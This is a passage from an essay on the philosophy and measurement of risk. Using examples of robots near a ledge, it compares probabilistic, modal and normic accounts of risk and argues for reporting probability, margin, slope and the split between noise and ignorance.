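In the robot example, ignorance matters a lot, but aversion to ambiguity adds little. Averaging over the two skids increases the best margin by 3.7 cm. An operator so averse to ambiguity that they plan only for the 3 cm skid would choose 13.1 cm, just half a centimetre more than averaging gives. The worse possibility already dominates the average, so giving it extra weight hardly changes the margin. The climate models are far more complicated, and their small premiums may have other causes.

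### Equal odds, different distances

Two robots each have a 3 in 10 million chance of falling off a ledge. The near robot aims to stop 5 mm from the ledge, and its skid has a standard deviation of 1 mm, so it falls only if it overshoots by five standard deviations. The far robot stops 5 metres from the ledge and can fall only if its brake, its emergency brake and a safety barrier all fail. Each of these three has a 0.66% chance of failing, independently of the others. Is the near robot in more danger?

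In *Risk* (2015), Duncan Pritchard argued that the usual account of risk as probability misses something. On his "modal" account, an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to happen. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with a worn-out car that is always close to breaking down because only one failing part has to give way.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) examines in detail Pritchard's best-known cases, which involve two bombs. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other explodes if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of 14 million to one against each explosion, but considers the lottery bomb much riskier because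 only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people about the two cases. Most judged the risks equal, and about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. Even so, the most common preference was for the second bomb. Perhaps this is because people don't believe the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to one on a similar football result. If all three events were that unlikely and independent, the odds against the second bomb exploding would be 125 billion to one. People may also find a lottery draw easier to imagine than a Polish-speaking Queen.

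Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, don't think that such mental shortcuts explain the intuition. People normally use shortcuts when they lack the relevant facts, but here they know the probabilities are equal and some still see a difference. Hirvelä and Paterson argue that calling that judgment an error assumes that risk is nothing but probability.

The modal account has a serious problem when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the world doesn't have to change at all for the asbestos to be there, so the modal risk is as high as possible. The same is true of a robot with perfect brakes and a poor map. If the ledge is in fact at 95 cm, the modal risk of aiming for 96 cm is maximal, however small the sender reasonably thinks the danger is. The sender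 could correctly call the risk low only if the ledge were further away, and they don't know whether it is. If the danger is a skid instead, we can at least ask how long the skid would have to be to take the robot over the ledge, without knowing how the run will end.

Ebert and colleagues therefore propose a "normic" account, on which an event is riskier if it would need less explanation. A lottery result needs no explanation, whereas three bizarre events would. We might attribute an unusually long skid to chance, but we would look for a common cause if two brakes and a barrier failed together. They don't think normic risk can replace probability. If the lottery had 99 numbers instead of 49, the odds would lengthen to about a billion to one, but the bomb would be just as risky as before on both the modal and normic accounts. They suggest that probabilistic and normic risk are both legitimate,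 and leave open which should apply in a given situation.

Both non-probabilistic accounts also imply that the risk of either of two events happening is only as high as the larger of their individual risks. Ebert and colleagues see some merit in this, because courts and regulators often treat a danger as small if each way it could arise carries only a small risk. But this reasoning would be dangerous for a robot that has to pass many ledges, because small independent risks add up.

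Hirvelä and Paterson combine closeness and probability in one score. They weight every possible world by its similarity to the actual one, scale the weights to add up to 1, and add the weights of the worlds in which the harm occurs. In their example, five worlds have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. A harm that occurs only in one of the 0.7 worlds scores 23%, and one that occurs only in the 0.1 world scores 3%. The scores add up as probabilities do, so small risks can accumulate. True statements also aren't automatically at maximal risk.

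Acting on such a score, though, can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the operators can remove only one of two hazards, a near one with a risk of 2 in a million or a remote one with a risk of 3 in a million. If the score gives enough weight to closeness, they will remove the near one. Over many such choices, they would lose more robots than operators who looked only at the probabilities.

Distance to the edge should still influence decisions when it shows how the estimated probability could be wrong. If the near robot's true skid is 2 mm instead of 1 mm, its risk is 0.6%, about 20,000 times the estimate. If each of the far robot's three safeguards is twice as likely to fail as the operators think, its risk is only eight times the estimate. But if one fault, such as a loss of power, disables all three at once, the far robot's risk rises to 0.66%, slightly above the near robot's 0.6%, despite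 being farther from the edge.

The far robot may also give a warning. If its first brake fails, the operators can stop using it before the other brakes fail. The near robot may show nothing unusual until it falls. If the robot runs only once, unattended, and the probabilities are certainly correct, neither consideration applies, and I see no reason to prefer the far robot.

### Four things to report

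The robot's operators would have to report the catastrophe probability, the margin in units of s, the slope, and how much of s is noise and how much is ignorance for a reader to recover the cliff. For example, they might report a risk of 2.3% at a target of 96 cm, a margin of 2s, a slope of 2.7 percentage points per centimetre, and an s that combines 1.2 cm of noise with 1.6 cm of ignorance.

An agent making a single choice by expected value needs the probability, as in the argument for smoothness. Giving the slope addresses the charge of emptiness, because readers can compare it with the agent's steps. They can also use it to calculate the noise width, s. For a straight ledge and a normal curve, the slope at a margin of two noise widths is φ(2)/s, or 0.054/s. A slope of 0.027 per centimetre therefore means that s is 2 cm and the margin is 4 cm, which puts the best estimate of the ledge at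 100 cm.

The margin addresses the philosophers' concern with closeness, because it shows how unusual a deviation would have to be to cause a fall, and together with s it gives the distance. With a perfectly normal curve, the margin follows from the probability, since 2.3% always corresponds to two standard deviations, so a mismatch between them shows that the curve isn't normal. In the example with an uncertain skid, a normal curve would turn the 0.021% risk at 10 cm into a margin of 3.5 standard deviations, but the real margin is 4.5, so the tail is thicker than normal. On the floor with slots, the nearest slot is always less than half a noise width away, which for a single ledge would mean a risk above 30%. A reported risk of 10% with almost no slope would show that the hazard has some other shape.

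The split between noise and ignorance shows how much a survey could change the probability. An exact survey would remove the 1.6 cm of ignorance and leave the 1.2 cm of noise. The risk at 96 cm would then fall to 0.04% if the ledge was found to be at 100 cm, or rise to 4.8% if it was at 98 cm. Readers also need the split to judge whether several robots are likely to fall together.

Reporting two widths doesn't address the second objection, which was doubt about the noise width itself. To address it, the operators should report the risk for each plausible value of s, much as nuclear engineers draw a family of fragility curves. For the robot with the uncertain skid and a 10 cm margin, they would report 0.043% for a skid of 3 cm, practically zero for 1 cm, and the average of 0.021%.
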